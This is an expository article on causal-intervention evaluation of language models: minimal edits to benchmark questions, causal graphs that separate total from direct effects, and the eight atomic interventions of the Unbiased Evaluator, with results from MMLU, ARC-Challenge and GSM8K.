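# Causal-intervention evaluation of language models: controlled edits to test questions as a measure of robustness

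## Why a fixed set of test questions can mislead, and what an intervention adds

Causal-intervention evaluation tests a language model by changing one thing about an existing exam question, such as a number or the order of the options, and comparing the model's answers before and after. Because everything else stays the same, the tester can attribute a difference in the answers to the change. The method responds to weaknesses in the usual way of comparing models, which is to give them all the same questions in the same form and count the right answers.

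### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key. The answer that the key marks as correct is called the gold answer. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that testers always ask the same questions in the same form.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a collection of about 15,900 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. To test a model, they give it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the question with options A to D, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, and whichever of the four letters has the highest probability counts as its answer. The score is the accuracy, the share of answers that match the key:

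accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[rᵢ = gᵢ]

Here n is the number of questions, rᵢ is the model's answer to question i, gᵢ is the gold answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020. In *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured 86.2% for Google's Gemini 2.0.

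Two other benchmarks appear as often as MMLU in work on controlled edits. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC-Challenge, a set of 2,590 school science questions that two simple programs both answered wrongly. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps and require a numerical answer rather than a choice among options.

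### Why a score can differ from ability

A score reflects ability only if the model had to work out the answers and the key is right. Both conditions fail fairly often.

A model can answer some test questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. One school science question asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. A program that only counts which words appear near each other on the web picks "pressure", because "barometer" and "pressure" appear together far more often than they would by chance. Clark and colleagues built such a program and kept the question out of ARC-Challenge because the program could answer it. Their filter catches questions that can be answered by word association or simple text search, but question writers also introduce other patterns that hint at the answer. In the SNLI dataset, a model must decide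 whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) notes that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI pairs where one sentence follows from the other. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It got 69% right, though the task requires both sentences and guessing would get only a third right.

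The answer key can also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each MMLU subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Virology was the worst subject: 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong answer marked correct. In one Virology question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In one Formal Logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing. The estimated share of faulty questions is large compared with the differences that people read off leaderboards. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were 0.6 points apart on MMLU, less than a tenth of that share. When Gema and colleagues dropped the faulty Virology questions,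 the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first.

Newer benchmarks also contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 test items, about half of them for a wrong gold answer. The auditors checked only items that at least one strong model had missed, so they would not have caught a bad item on which every model agreed with the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found mistakes from GSM8K copied unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. Editing benchmark questions can also preserve errors, because shuffling the options of a question with a wrong key only moves the wrong answer to another letter. Wrong keys can make models look better as well as worse. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model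 Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the day still failed some elementary word problems, which noise in the labels had hidden.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Benchmarks are posted on public websites and developers train models on web text, so a model may reproduce an answer it has seen without solving the question. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so the evidence is mostly indirect. One source of evidence is how often a model agrees with wrong gold answers, since a capable model has little reason to give them unless they were in its training data. Land and Bikel checked this for 114 models, including several reward models, which developers train to judge the quality of responses. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with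 the wrong gold answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data came from the same pool of public datasets as the benchmarks. This is consistent with contamination, but also with a developer tuning the model too closely to one benchmark, and Land and Bikel accept that they cannot tell which from the responses alone.

Gema and colleagues report a similar possible sign of memorisation in MMLU. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by their count, 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty logic questions have more than one correct option. A model that picks one of the correct options will often match the key by luck.

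### Observing and intervening

Suppose a model gets 80% of short questions right and 60% of long ones. The gap could come from length or from subject matter. The long questions in MMLU include legal scenarios and patient histories, and law and medicine may be hard at any length. Subject matter is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both length and difficulty, so long questions can have low scores even if length does no harm.

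To find out whether length causes the poor results on the long questions, the tester has to lengthen a short one. An example from ARC-Challenge is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the gold answer is luster. The word-counting program got this question wrong because "mineral" and "hardness" often occur together. The tester adds two irrelevant sentences before the question, saying that a class is studying rocks and that the teacher has laid some samples on a table. The question, the options, their order and the gold answer stay the same. If the model answered "luster" before and answers "hardness" now, the added text is the likely cause. Repeating the edit on several hundred short questions gives an average effect. If accuracy stays at 80%, something other than length explains the poor results.

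An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor of a question while the others stay fixed. Its effect can be hard to isolate because many models answer with some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers without any edit. Testers also can't lengthen a question without adding words, which may distract a model for reasons other than length. They therefore repeat their runs and compare the edit's effect with that of harmless edits of a similar size.

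In causal inference, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a factor from changing it. If L is the length of the question and R is the model's answer, P(R | L = long) is the probability of an answer among questions that happen to be long. P(R | do(L = long)) is the probability of that answer after someone has made the question long, regardless of its subject. In general, do(X = x) means setting the factor X to the value x and leaving everything else alone.

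A causal graph is a diagram of the assumptions. Each factor is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first directly influences the second. In the example, arrows run from subject to length, from subject to difficulty, and from difficulty to the answer. The tester wants to know whether an arrow also runs from length to the answer. The operation do(L = long) deletes every arrow pointing into length, because the subject no longer determines how long the question is. If length and the answer still vary together after that, length must be influencing the answer.

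Because testers of language models write the questions, they can control the factor they are studying and give the same model versions of a question with and without it, each from a fresh start. Epidemiologists, by contrast, often cannot assign the exposure they study and can never observe the same patient both with and without it.

### Robustness and sensitivity

A good reader ignores what does not matter and responds to what does. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, turned this into two measurable properties. One of their problems has Mark with 12 trees in his backyard, planting 13 more. If somebody retells the story in other words, the answer should stay at 25, and a model that keeps to 25 shows robustness. If Mark plants 14, the answer should become 26, and a model that follows shows sensitivity. The mineral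 question allows edits of both kinds:

| Edit to the mineral question | Correct answer afterwards | Property under test |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the places of "luster" and "hardness" | luster, now under D | robustness |
| Add two idle sentences in front | luster | robustness |
| Replace "just by looking at it" with "by scratching it" | hardness | sensitivity |
| Remove "luster" and allow the reply that no option fits | no option fits | sensitivity |

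Neither robustness nor responsiveness is much use alone. A model that answered "luster" to all four versions would be perfectly robust without understanding the question, and one that changed its answer after every edit would look responsive but be wrong half the time.

Recent models fall short on both counts. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied edits such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to eight benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. A single edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, and typos alone lowered the MMLU score of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, by about 2%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested sensitivity by rewriting grade-school problems so that they no longer had an answer. The four models tested reliably refused when essential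 information was missing, but tended to calculate a number anyway when the problem rested on an impossible premise.

### From edited reviews to language models

The idea of making the smallest possible edit developed in 2019 and 2020, in research on programs that classify text. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". A small neural network scored 79.3% on the original reviews and 55.7% on the rewritten ones. Kaushik and colleagues also gave the loose term "spurious" a causal definition, by which a feature is spurious if changing it would leave the correct label the same. The smallest edit depends partly on who makes it, since when two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about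 a quarter.

Gardner and colleagues asked experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, to make small edits to test questions that in most cases change the correct answer. An original question and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it answers every question in the set correctly. On DROP, a reading test that involves numbers, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it passed 39% of the sets. To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the ten datasets, with different people writing and answering the questions. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions. They also pointed out that a contrast set can expose a failure, but passing it does not prove the ability, because nobody can write every possible edited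 version of a question. This limit applies to all later work of this kind.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not matter and expects the same output. In a directional test, the tester expects the edit to move the output in a particular direction. Google's commercial sentiment detection tool failed 20.8% of the invariance tests in which only a place name changed. In directional tests, adding a rude phrase such as "You are lame." to a message made the tool's verdict more positive in 34.6% of cases. An invariance test only compares two outputs, so it doesn't need an answer key, which is an advantage because many answer keys contain errors.

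The programs in these studies had mostly learned one task from one known dataset, so quirks in that dataset were the first explanation to consider for misleading scores. General language models learn from large amounts of text that outsiders cannot inspect, so their scores may also reflect contamination, meaning that test questions appeared in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues extended the minimal edit to these models, using do-notation and an explicit causal graph, and tested thirteen GPT-type models on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues later applied random permitted combinations of eight small edits to MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. Each of the seven leading models in their main comparison lost between 5 and 22 points on each benchmark. These losses alone do not show whether the models had memorised the original questions or the edited ones were harder.

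### Two neighbouring kinds of research

In causal-intervention evaluation, the tester does the causal reasoning, and the questions can be about any subject, such as spelling or tax law. Because of the word "causal", the method can be confused with testing whether a model can reason about causes. ARC-Challenge, for example, includes a question about what else would have to be true for Earth to sustain life if the Sun were larger. Answering it takes some causal reasoning, but there is no intervention unless the tester changes the question.

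Other researchers intervene inside the model. They overwrite some of its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a question, and observe how the output changes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses this approach to examine how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks an answer letter on MMLU questions. This approach can locate the parts of the model that produce an answer, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give for their strongest models. Editing the question requires only sending text and reading the reply. It can show that moving an option changed the answer, but not what happened inside the model.

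## A test question drawn as a causal graph

A model's answer can change after an edit because the correct answer changed or because the model reacted to something irrelevant. To separate these causes, Stolfo and colleagues drew a causal graph of an arithmetic word problem and chose edits that change particular parts of it.

### The parts of a word problem

Take the problem in which Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The numbers are the operands, N. The text with blanks in place of the numbers is the template, T. A template contains the operations, O, here a single addition, and the surface text, S, which is everything that makes no difference to the arithmetic, such as Mark and his backyard. The operations and the operands together determine the correct result, G:

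G = f_O(N) = 12 + 13 = 25

The model's answer is R, which may or may not equal G.

An ideal solver works out from the story that it has to add, adds the two numbers and gives the result. In the graph, this is the path from O and N through G to R. Stolfo and colleagues use this path as a standard of good reasoning, without claiming to know that people solve problems this way. They cite research suggesting that language and mathematical reasoning are independent in humans.

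A language model might reach its answer by other routes, so the graph also has arrows that skip G. The arrow S → R stands for a reaction to the wording, for example if the model tends to give small answers to stories about sharing sweets. The arrow N → R stands for a reaction to the numbers, for example if the model favours numbers that were common in its training data. The arrow O → R stands for a model that recognises an addition and gives a largish number without adding. The model never receives G, so the wanted arrow G → R is shorthand for the model working out the result itself.

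### Total and direct effects

The total causal effect (TCE) of one factor on another is its effect along all the paths between them. The direct causal effect (DCE) is its effect along the single arrow that joins them. The operands (N) can affect the model's answer (R) through the correct result (G), along the wanted path N → G → R, or directly, along the unwanted arrow N → R. If the tester changes 12 + 13 to 12 + 20, the correct result becomes 32, so the answer may change along either path and the tester can't tell which. If the tester changes it to 10 + 15 instead, the correct result is still 25, so any change in the model's answer must come from the direct effect of the operands.

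| Edit to the tree problem | Correct result | Effect it measures | Ideal solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers become 10 and 15 | stays 25 | direct effect of the numbers | still answers 25 |
| The numbers become 12 and 20 | becomes 32 | total effect of the numbers | answers 32 |
| A new story that also adds 12 and 13 | stays 25 | direct effect of the surface text | still answers 25 |
| A new story with 12 boxes of 13 pencils | becomes 156 | total effect of the template | answers 156 |

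Suppose a model doubles the larger number and subtracts one. It gets the original problem right, because 2 × 13 − 1 = 25. When the numbers become 12 and 20, it answers 39, which is wrong, but its answer has changed, as a good solver's would. When the numbers become 10 and 15, it answers 29, which exposes the shortcut because its answer should have stayed at 25.

To put this in mathematical terms, let P be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers before the edit, P′ the probabilities afterwards, and δ(P, P′) a measure of the difference between them. The two effects of the operands are averages of δ over new numbers n′:

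TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N)

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N | G)

In both lines, P′ = P(R | T, do(N = n′)). The direct effect uses only new numbers that give the same result as the original ones. The formula for the total effect does not require the result to change, but in the experiments the new numbers always changed it.

To test the effect of the text, the tester keeps the numbers and swaps in another template. For example, a question about a shop that orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts becomes one about 17 friends who each need 6 tickets for a roller coaster. The answer to both is 102, so a change in the model's answer counts towards the direct effect of S. Testers can't change the operation without also changing some of the wording, so they can't measure the effect of O by itself. Stolfo and colleagues instead compare the total effect of T with the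 direct effect of S. The difference is only a rough measure of how much the operation matters, because an answer that either the wording or the operation alone would have changed counts only once.

A large direct effect shows that a model is unreliable, but it doesn't explain why. In another pair of questions, a school's 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each become 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each, and the total stays at 130. A model that can multiply by 10 but gets 65 × 2 wrong will change its answer. This adds to the direct effect of the numbers, even if the model doesn't favour familiar numbers. Swapping a whole story also changes its length and vocabulary. Isolating a single feature of a text is difficult in general, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) addresses this problem with statistical methods.

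Stolfo and colleagues changed how they defined an effect between versions of the work. Their 2022 workshop paper defined it as the difference between the model's expected answer before and after the edit, so a rise of 5 on one problem and a fall of 5 on another cancel out. The full paper, published in 2023, measures the difference for each pair of original and edited questions before averaging, so both changes count.

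### Two measures of change

The simpler choice for δ is the change in prediction. If r is the model's most probable answer before the edit and r′ its most probable answer afterwards, then

δ_cp = 1[r ≠ r′]

which is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many pairs, this is the share of pairs on which the answer changes. An ideal solver would score 0 on the direct effects and 1 on the total effects.

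The measure does not depend on whether either answer is right. A model that guesses at random among 300 numbers changes its answer almost every time, so it scores close to 1 on both effects. The gap between the total and the direct effect is therefore more informative than either number alone. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by deleting the question from each problem, which left the models nothing to solve, and the gap disappeared.

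Their other measure, the relative change in confidence, does use the correct results. With g as the correct result before the edit and g′ as the correct result afterwards, it is

δ_rcc = ½ · [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ]

Suppose Mark plants 20 trees instead of 13, which changes the correct answer from 25 to 32. The model's probability for 25 falls from 0.60 to 0.03, and its probability for 32 rises from 0.02 to 0.50. The two fractions are 0.57/0.03 = 19 and 0.48/0.02 = 24, and their average is 21.5. If an edit instead keeps the answer at 25 and the probability of 25 falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the measure is only about 0.02.

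This measure can pick up a shift in the right direction before the model's answer changes, but it has no upper limit, and small probabilities inflate it. If the probability of the new correct result rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, the second fraction is 999, though the model may still give a wrong answer a probability as high as 0.9.

### Results for models up to 2023

Stolfo and colleagues took their problems from three existing collections, using 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three. They turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the answer would come next. They used no numbers above 300 so that the models would treat each one as a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. This let them read the probability of each answer directly, without sampling replies.

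They generated 500 pairs per template for each kind of edit, or 218,500 pairs for the two-operand problems. Limited resources restricted them to 20 pairs per template for the larger models, including GPT-3. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so GPT-3's confidence figures are approximate.

The thirteen models ranged from a compressed version of GPT-2 to versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The smallest models rarely changed their answers after any edit, which made them look robust. The compressed GPT-2 gave extra probability to certain results, such as 10, 20 and 30, and little to the correct one overall. Medium-sized models changed their answers more often, but about as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed.

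For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the total effect of the numbers was about 1,000 times the direct effect when measured by relative change in confidence, but the two effects differed by 5.2 percentage points when measured by change in prediction. GPT-NeoX was shifting probability towards the right results, but this hardly affected which answer was most likely.

Davinci-003, the most recent GPT-3 version in the study, did far better. It changed its answer after 17% of the edits to the numbers that preserved the result, and Stolfo and colleagues report a difference of 84% between the total and direct effects. It must therefore have changed its answer after nearly every edit that altered the result. For edits to the text, the difference was 76%. On problems with three operands, however, Davinci-003 changed its answer after 87% of the edits to the numbers that preserved the result.

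To find out whether size or instruction training explained the improvement, the researchers tested the LLaMA models and Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Within the LLaMA family, the gap between the effects grew with size. But even the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, had a gap of 9.0 points, wider than the much larger GPT-NeoX's. Instruction training raised it only to 9.5 points, and Alpaca became more robust largely by becoming less sensitive. OpenAI had not published enough about its training methods to determine why Davinci-003 was better.

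Models tended to show larger total effects and smaller direct effects on templates they answered more accurately, as the framework predicts. The correlations were modest, between 0.24 and 0.49 in absolute value, so the effects provide information that accuracy does not.

These results are out of date. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured accuracies between 92% and 98% for seven leading models on the longer problems of GSM8K, before any edits. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the graph has no node for that text. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds this node between the instruction and the answer. Its tests replace the written reasoning with random reasoning, or insert a false hint into the instruction, and check which of these changes the answer.

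Other researchers have kept the causal approach but replaced the measures. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) uses two quantities from Pearl's work. The probability of necessity is the probability that, when a condition and an outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the condition. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that, when neither occurred, adding the condition would have produced the outcome. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports error rates based on these quantities for 50 GSM8K questions. OpenAI's o1 did best, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models with 8 billion parameters did worst. Fifty questions are too few to distinguish models with similar error rates.

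### The same design outside arithmetic

*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applies the design to logical inference. In each question, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it in a single term. For example, "I do not have any sugar" implies "I do not have any brown sugar", but having sugar does not imply having brown sugar. The correct answer depends on the type of sentence and on how the two terms are related, much as the answer to an arithmetic problem depends on the operation and the numbers. Changing the sentence can affect the model's answer through the sentence's logic or its wording, and the total effect includes both.

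One version of the RoBERTa model scored 94% on MNLI, a standard benchmark for this task, but was among the least sensitive models when a change of sentence altered the correct answer. A version with extra training on HELP, a dataset designed for this kind of logic, was among the most sensitive but scored only 67% on MNLI. When the terms were changed, this second version changed its answer in 75% of the cases where it should have, up from 61% for the first, and in 28% of the cases where it should not have, down from 34%. Some improvement is expected, since HELP teaches the skill being tested. But anyone choosing between the two versions by their MNLI scores would have picked the one whose answers depended less on the logic of the sentence.

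### A graph that leaves out the model's reply

Chen and colleagues also present their test, the Unbiased Evaluator, as a causal graph, but theirs ends at the gold answer and has no node for the model's answer. Its nodes are the parts of the question, some unobserved "latent" variables, and the gold answer. They label the gold answer R, the letter used for the model's answer in the arithmetic graph. In their example, "Is 9.8 bigger than 9.11?", the options are A for true and B for false, and the parts of the question include the two numbers, the word "bigger", the option letters, and the words "True" and "False". The accompanying text does describe a language model reasoning over these parts to reach an answer.

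The graph helps keep the answer key correct. If the tester swaps the two options, the gold answer moves from A to B. If the tester replaces "bigger" with "smaller", the gold answer changes from true to false. These changes correspond to the part of the arithmetic graph that leads to G. Any test of this kind needs to track them, especially one that applies several of eight possible edits to the same question. Chen and colleagues seem to have done this correctly, since human checkers accepted more than 99% of the answers in a sample of 500 edited questions.

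The graph does not support conclusions about the model's behaviour. No arrow leads to the reply, so no total or direct effect on the reply can be defined, and no path can be marked as unwanted. The graph also leaves the latent variables unspecified and omits contamination, the problem that the Unbiased Evaluator is meant to address. Representing contamination would require a node for the training data and an arrow from that node to the model's reply. In the arithmetic graph, a model that had memorised a problem would be responding directly to the problem's wording and numbers, through S → R and N → R. Stolfo and colleagues assume that the models have not seen the problems before, and list this assumption as a key limitation.

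The main comparison in Chen and colleagues is causal even without a complete graph. They apply the edits at random and compare each model's accuracy on the edited and original questions, so the difference estimates the effect of the whole editing procedure on accuracy. This difference cannot separate robustness from sensitivity, because a model loses a point both when it changes an answer it should have kept and when it keeps an answer it should have changed. The random combinations include edits that should change the answer and edits that should not, and the overall score adds the two kinds of failure together.

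Chen and colleagues also describe their method as interpretable, because testers can compare the original question with a version in which one part has changed. This works when testers apply one edit at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ARC-Challenge. In the main results, the same question can have several edits, so testers cannot trace a lower score to any one of them.

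### The case for stating causal assumptions

Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, argue that evaluators should write down their causal assumptions. Jin and Schölkopf also worked on the arithmetic framework, so this is partly a case for their own approach. They observe that a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In their example, a gangster has to collect $10,000 at about $800 a stop, with ten minutes per stop, and wants to know if he can start at 4:30 and eat before 7:00. A chatbot correctly said yes, since 13 stops take a little over two hours. But it had calculated 200 minutes, which would have kept him busy until 7:50. Accuracy alone cannot show that a model got the right answer for the right reason, because that is a claim about causes.

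Causal graphs can show three common patterns. One is confounding by a known factor, such as overlap between a benchmark and the training data. Another is mediation, where one factor influences another partly through something in between, as the operands in an arithmetic question influence the model's answer through the correct result. The third is spurious correlation, where two things vary together because of a common cause that is usually unknown. What the tester should hold fixed depends on the pattern and the effect being measured. In the arithmetic example, holding the correct result fixed is right for measuring the operands' direct effect on the answer, but would be a mistake for measuring the total effect, which includes the path through the correct result.

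Their discussion of number frequency shows how a graph can expose an untested assumption. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in their training data, but they acknowledged that their experiments showed only a correlation. An arrow from frequency to accuracy would assume that frequency causes the improvement, when something else might make a number both common and easy. The same caution applies to the arrow N → R in the arithmetic graph. Changing the operands can show that a model reacts to particular numbers, but not that their frequency is the reason.

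Leeb and colleagues also describe a case where they think treating a problem causally led to a better method. Some classifiers learn to rely on single words that happen to occur with a label. A 2021 paper proved that, to remove this association, edits to single words should change the correct label exactly half of the time. The proof assumed that each word is independent of the rest of the text, which is unrealistic, since replacing "very" with "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review. According to Leeb and colleagues, the same result follows more simply from a causal condition, and other researchers used a similar condition to build a training method that doesn't need this assumption.

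Researchers who use causal graphs accept that the available data often fit several graphs, and that the same problem can lead to different graphs depending on how they define the variables. They argue that a simplified graph can still be useful if it gives others something specific to test. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, breaks tasks into smaller ones and puts the right or wrong answer to a smaller task into the prompt. It explicitly assumes that testers cannot reliably observe whether a model has solved the smaller task, and can only control this by supplying the answer. Because the assumption is explicit, critics can challenge it, for instance by checking whether models treat an answer from the prompt as they would treat their own.

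*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case that also covers training and deployment. It distinguishes between identifiability, which is whether the data and stated assumptions are enough to determine an effect, and estimation, which is how accurately the effect can be calculated from limited data. For example, if an automated judge prefers long answers and nobody has collected human ratings, the effect of a design change on real users is not identifiable. Collecting more ratings from the same judge would give a more precise estimate of the change's effect on the judge's ratings, not of its effect on users.

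Most of their examples involve records of past use. If a company sends its hardest queries to its largest model, that model can look worse than it is. Testers who edit questions avoid this problem, but the cause of a drop in accuracy may still not be identifiable. If they have only the scores from before and after the edits, testing more questions will measure the drop more precisely but won't show whether the model had memorised the originals or the edits made the questions harder.

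Both papers argue for a research programme, and neither tests whether evaluators who draw a causal graph reach more accurate conclusions than those who do not. Frauen and colleagues also warn that adding causal methods to a model's training will not necessarily make it reason causally unless the assumptions behind those methods hold.

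## The eight atomic interventions and the rules for combining them

Chen and colleagues' Unbiased Evaluator uses eight edits, which they call Bags Of Atomic Interventions (BOAT). An atomic intervention changes a single element of a question, such as the order of its options. Six apply to multiple-choice questions, and the other two convert open-ended arithmetic problems into true/false or multiple-choice questions.

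### From an old question to a new one

The program starts with a benchmark question, its options if it has any, and its gold answer. It then does four things:

1. It draws a random combination of edits that the rules permit.
2. It makes the edits and adjusts the instructions to match.
3. It works out the new gold answer.
4. It puts five solved examples, edited in the same way, in front of the question.

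The result is a new prompt with a new gold answer. The program updates the answer key by tracking where the correct option went, which requires no knowledge of the subject. If shuffling moves that option from A to C, the gold answer becomes C. If Roman numerals then replace the letters, it becomes III. If the program deletes the correct option, the gold answer becomes N, the reply that no option is correct.

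Chen and colleagues illustrate the edits with their question about 9.8 and 9.11, where A is true and B is false, and with "1 + 1 = ?".

| Edit | The question afterwards | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor hint | The instructions add that the model should reply N if there is no answer | A |
| Distractor question | Is 9.8 bigger than 9.11? 1 + 1 = ? | A |
| Answer removal | The options are A: 2, B: False | N |
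| Option shuffling | The options are A: False, B: True | B |
| Label replacement | The options are I: True, II: False | I |
| Binary transformation | The model judges each option true or false | T F |
| Question jitter | 1 + 2 = 2? True or false? | F |
| Answer jitter | 1 + 1 = ? A: 0, B: 1, C: 2, D: 3 | C |

### The six multiple-choice edits

Option shuffling tests whether a model favours certain positions or has memorised that the answer to a particular question is A. With four options, a random order leaves the correct one in its old place a quarter of the time, so those questions don't test for this. Label replacement uses 1 to 4 or I to IV instead of A to D, and shows whether a model depends on the usual letters.

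The distractor hint is an instruction to reply N if no option is correct. One published example combines the hint with Roman numerals in a question about which step signals the beginning of photosynthesis. The gold answer is III, that chlorophyll in the leaf captures light energy. All the original options are still there, so a model that would have chosen III without the hint but replies N with it was not sure of its answer.

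The distractor question is a second question that the program picks at random from the same dataset. The prompt explains that only one of the two questions goes with the options. In one example, the first question asks what will most likely result from testing building designs against earthquakes, and the second asks what happens to the current in a circuit when the resistance doubles. All four options are about buildings, and the gold answer is that buildings will be safer. The intervention is meant to check whether the model understands the questions well enough to tell which one the options belong to. However, the real question comes first in every example that Chen and colleagues print. If it always does, the five solved examples teach the model to ignore the second question.

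Answer removal replaces some of the options with options from other questions. If it replaces the correct option, the gold answer becomes N; otherwise the gold answer stays the same. This can catch a model that picks the most plausible option without checking whether it is right. Chen and colleagues do not report how many options the program replaces, or how often it replaces the correct one. An option from another subject is easy to spot, so if the program usually replaces the correct option, a model can learn to reply N whenever one option looks out of place.

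Binary transformation combines the question with each option to make four statements, and the model has to judge whether each is true or false. In the published example, the question is why a polished metal ball looks shiny on a sunny day. The options are that the ball makes light, reflects it, absorbs it and then releases it, or absorbs it and keeps it inside, so the gold answer is F T F F. In the usual format, a model can find the right option by comparing it with the others, even if it could not judge each one separately. Binary transformation removes this help, but it also lowers the chance of guessing correctly. If a reply has to match the whole string, random guessing succeeds one time in 16, compared with one in four on the original question.

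Binary transformation doesn't work on every question. "Which of the following is a mammal?" makes little sense with a single option. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude questions with words such as "which" or "following" from this edit. That appears to rule out the ARC-Challenge mineral question, which begins "Which property of a mineral".

Some of these edits are more atomic than others. Option shuffling changes only the order of the answers. Binary transformation changes the instructions, the reply format and the number of judgements the model has to make, so if the score drops, a tester cannot tell which change caused it.

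### The two mathematics edits

GSM8K problems have no options to shuffle or remove. Question jitter changes a number in the problem, and the model has to classify a proposed answer as true or false. In the problem about Mark's trees, the edit might change the number he plants from 13 to 14 while the proposed answer stays at 25, so the gold answer is "false". A model that has memorised 25 from the original problem may output "true", so this edit tests for memorised results more directly than any other in BOAT.

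With this edit, the program also doesn't have to solve the new problem, because it assumes that a different number gives a different answer. This is usually but not always true. For example, 41 children need three buses that hold 20 each, and so do 42 children. The test also needs some problems where the proposed answer is right, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always replying "false". Chen and colleagues do not explain how they balance right and wrong proposed answers.

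Answer jitter leaves the problem unchanged and adds wrong options close to the correct result. For Mark's trees, these might be 23, 24 and 26. A model that makes a small addition error or only estimates might choose one of them. But the options can also help, since a model that calculates 35 can try again when 35 is not on the list. Once the problem has options, the program can also apply the multiple-choice edits.

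### How the program draws a combination

Each edit has a probability of 0.5, except binary transformation, which has a probability of 0.1 and cannot occur with any other edit. The hint, option shuffling and label replacement can occur together and with either the distractor question or answer removal, but those last two cannot occur together. Answer removal requires the hint, because otherwise the model could not say that the correct answer is missing. These rules allow 20 different combinations for a multiple-choice question, counting single edits. Chen and colleagues do not publish a table of allowed combinations for the two mathematics edits.

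They also do not say in what order the program makes its draws, so the share of questions that get each edit can only be estimated. Suppose it decides on binary transformation first. If that does not come up, it tosses a coin for each of the other edits, but considers answer removal only if the question has the hint and no distractor question. Then:

P(answer removal) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 11%

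P(no edit at all) = 0.9 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The hint, the distractor question, option shuffling and label replacement would each appear in 45% of questions, and the average question would have about two edits. N would be the correct reply to at most a quarter of the questions that offer it. A model would therefore lose few points by never replying N, but could lose many by replying N too readily.

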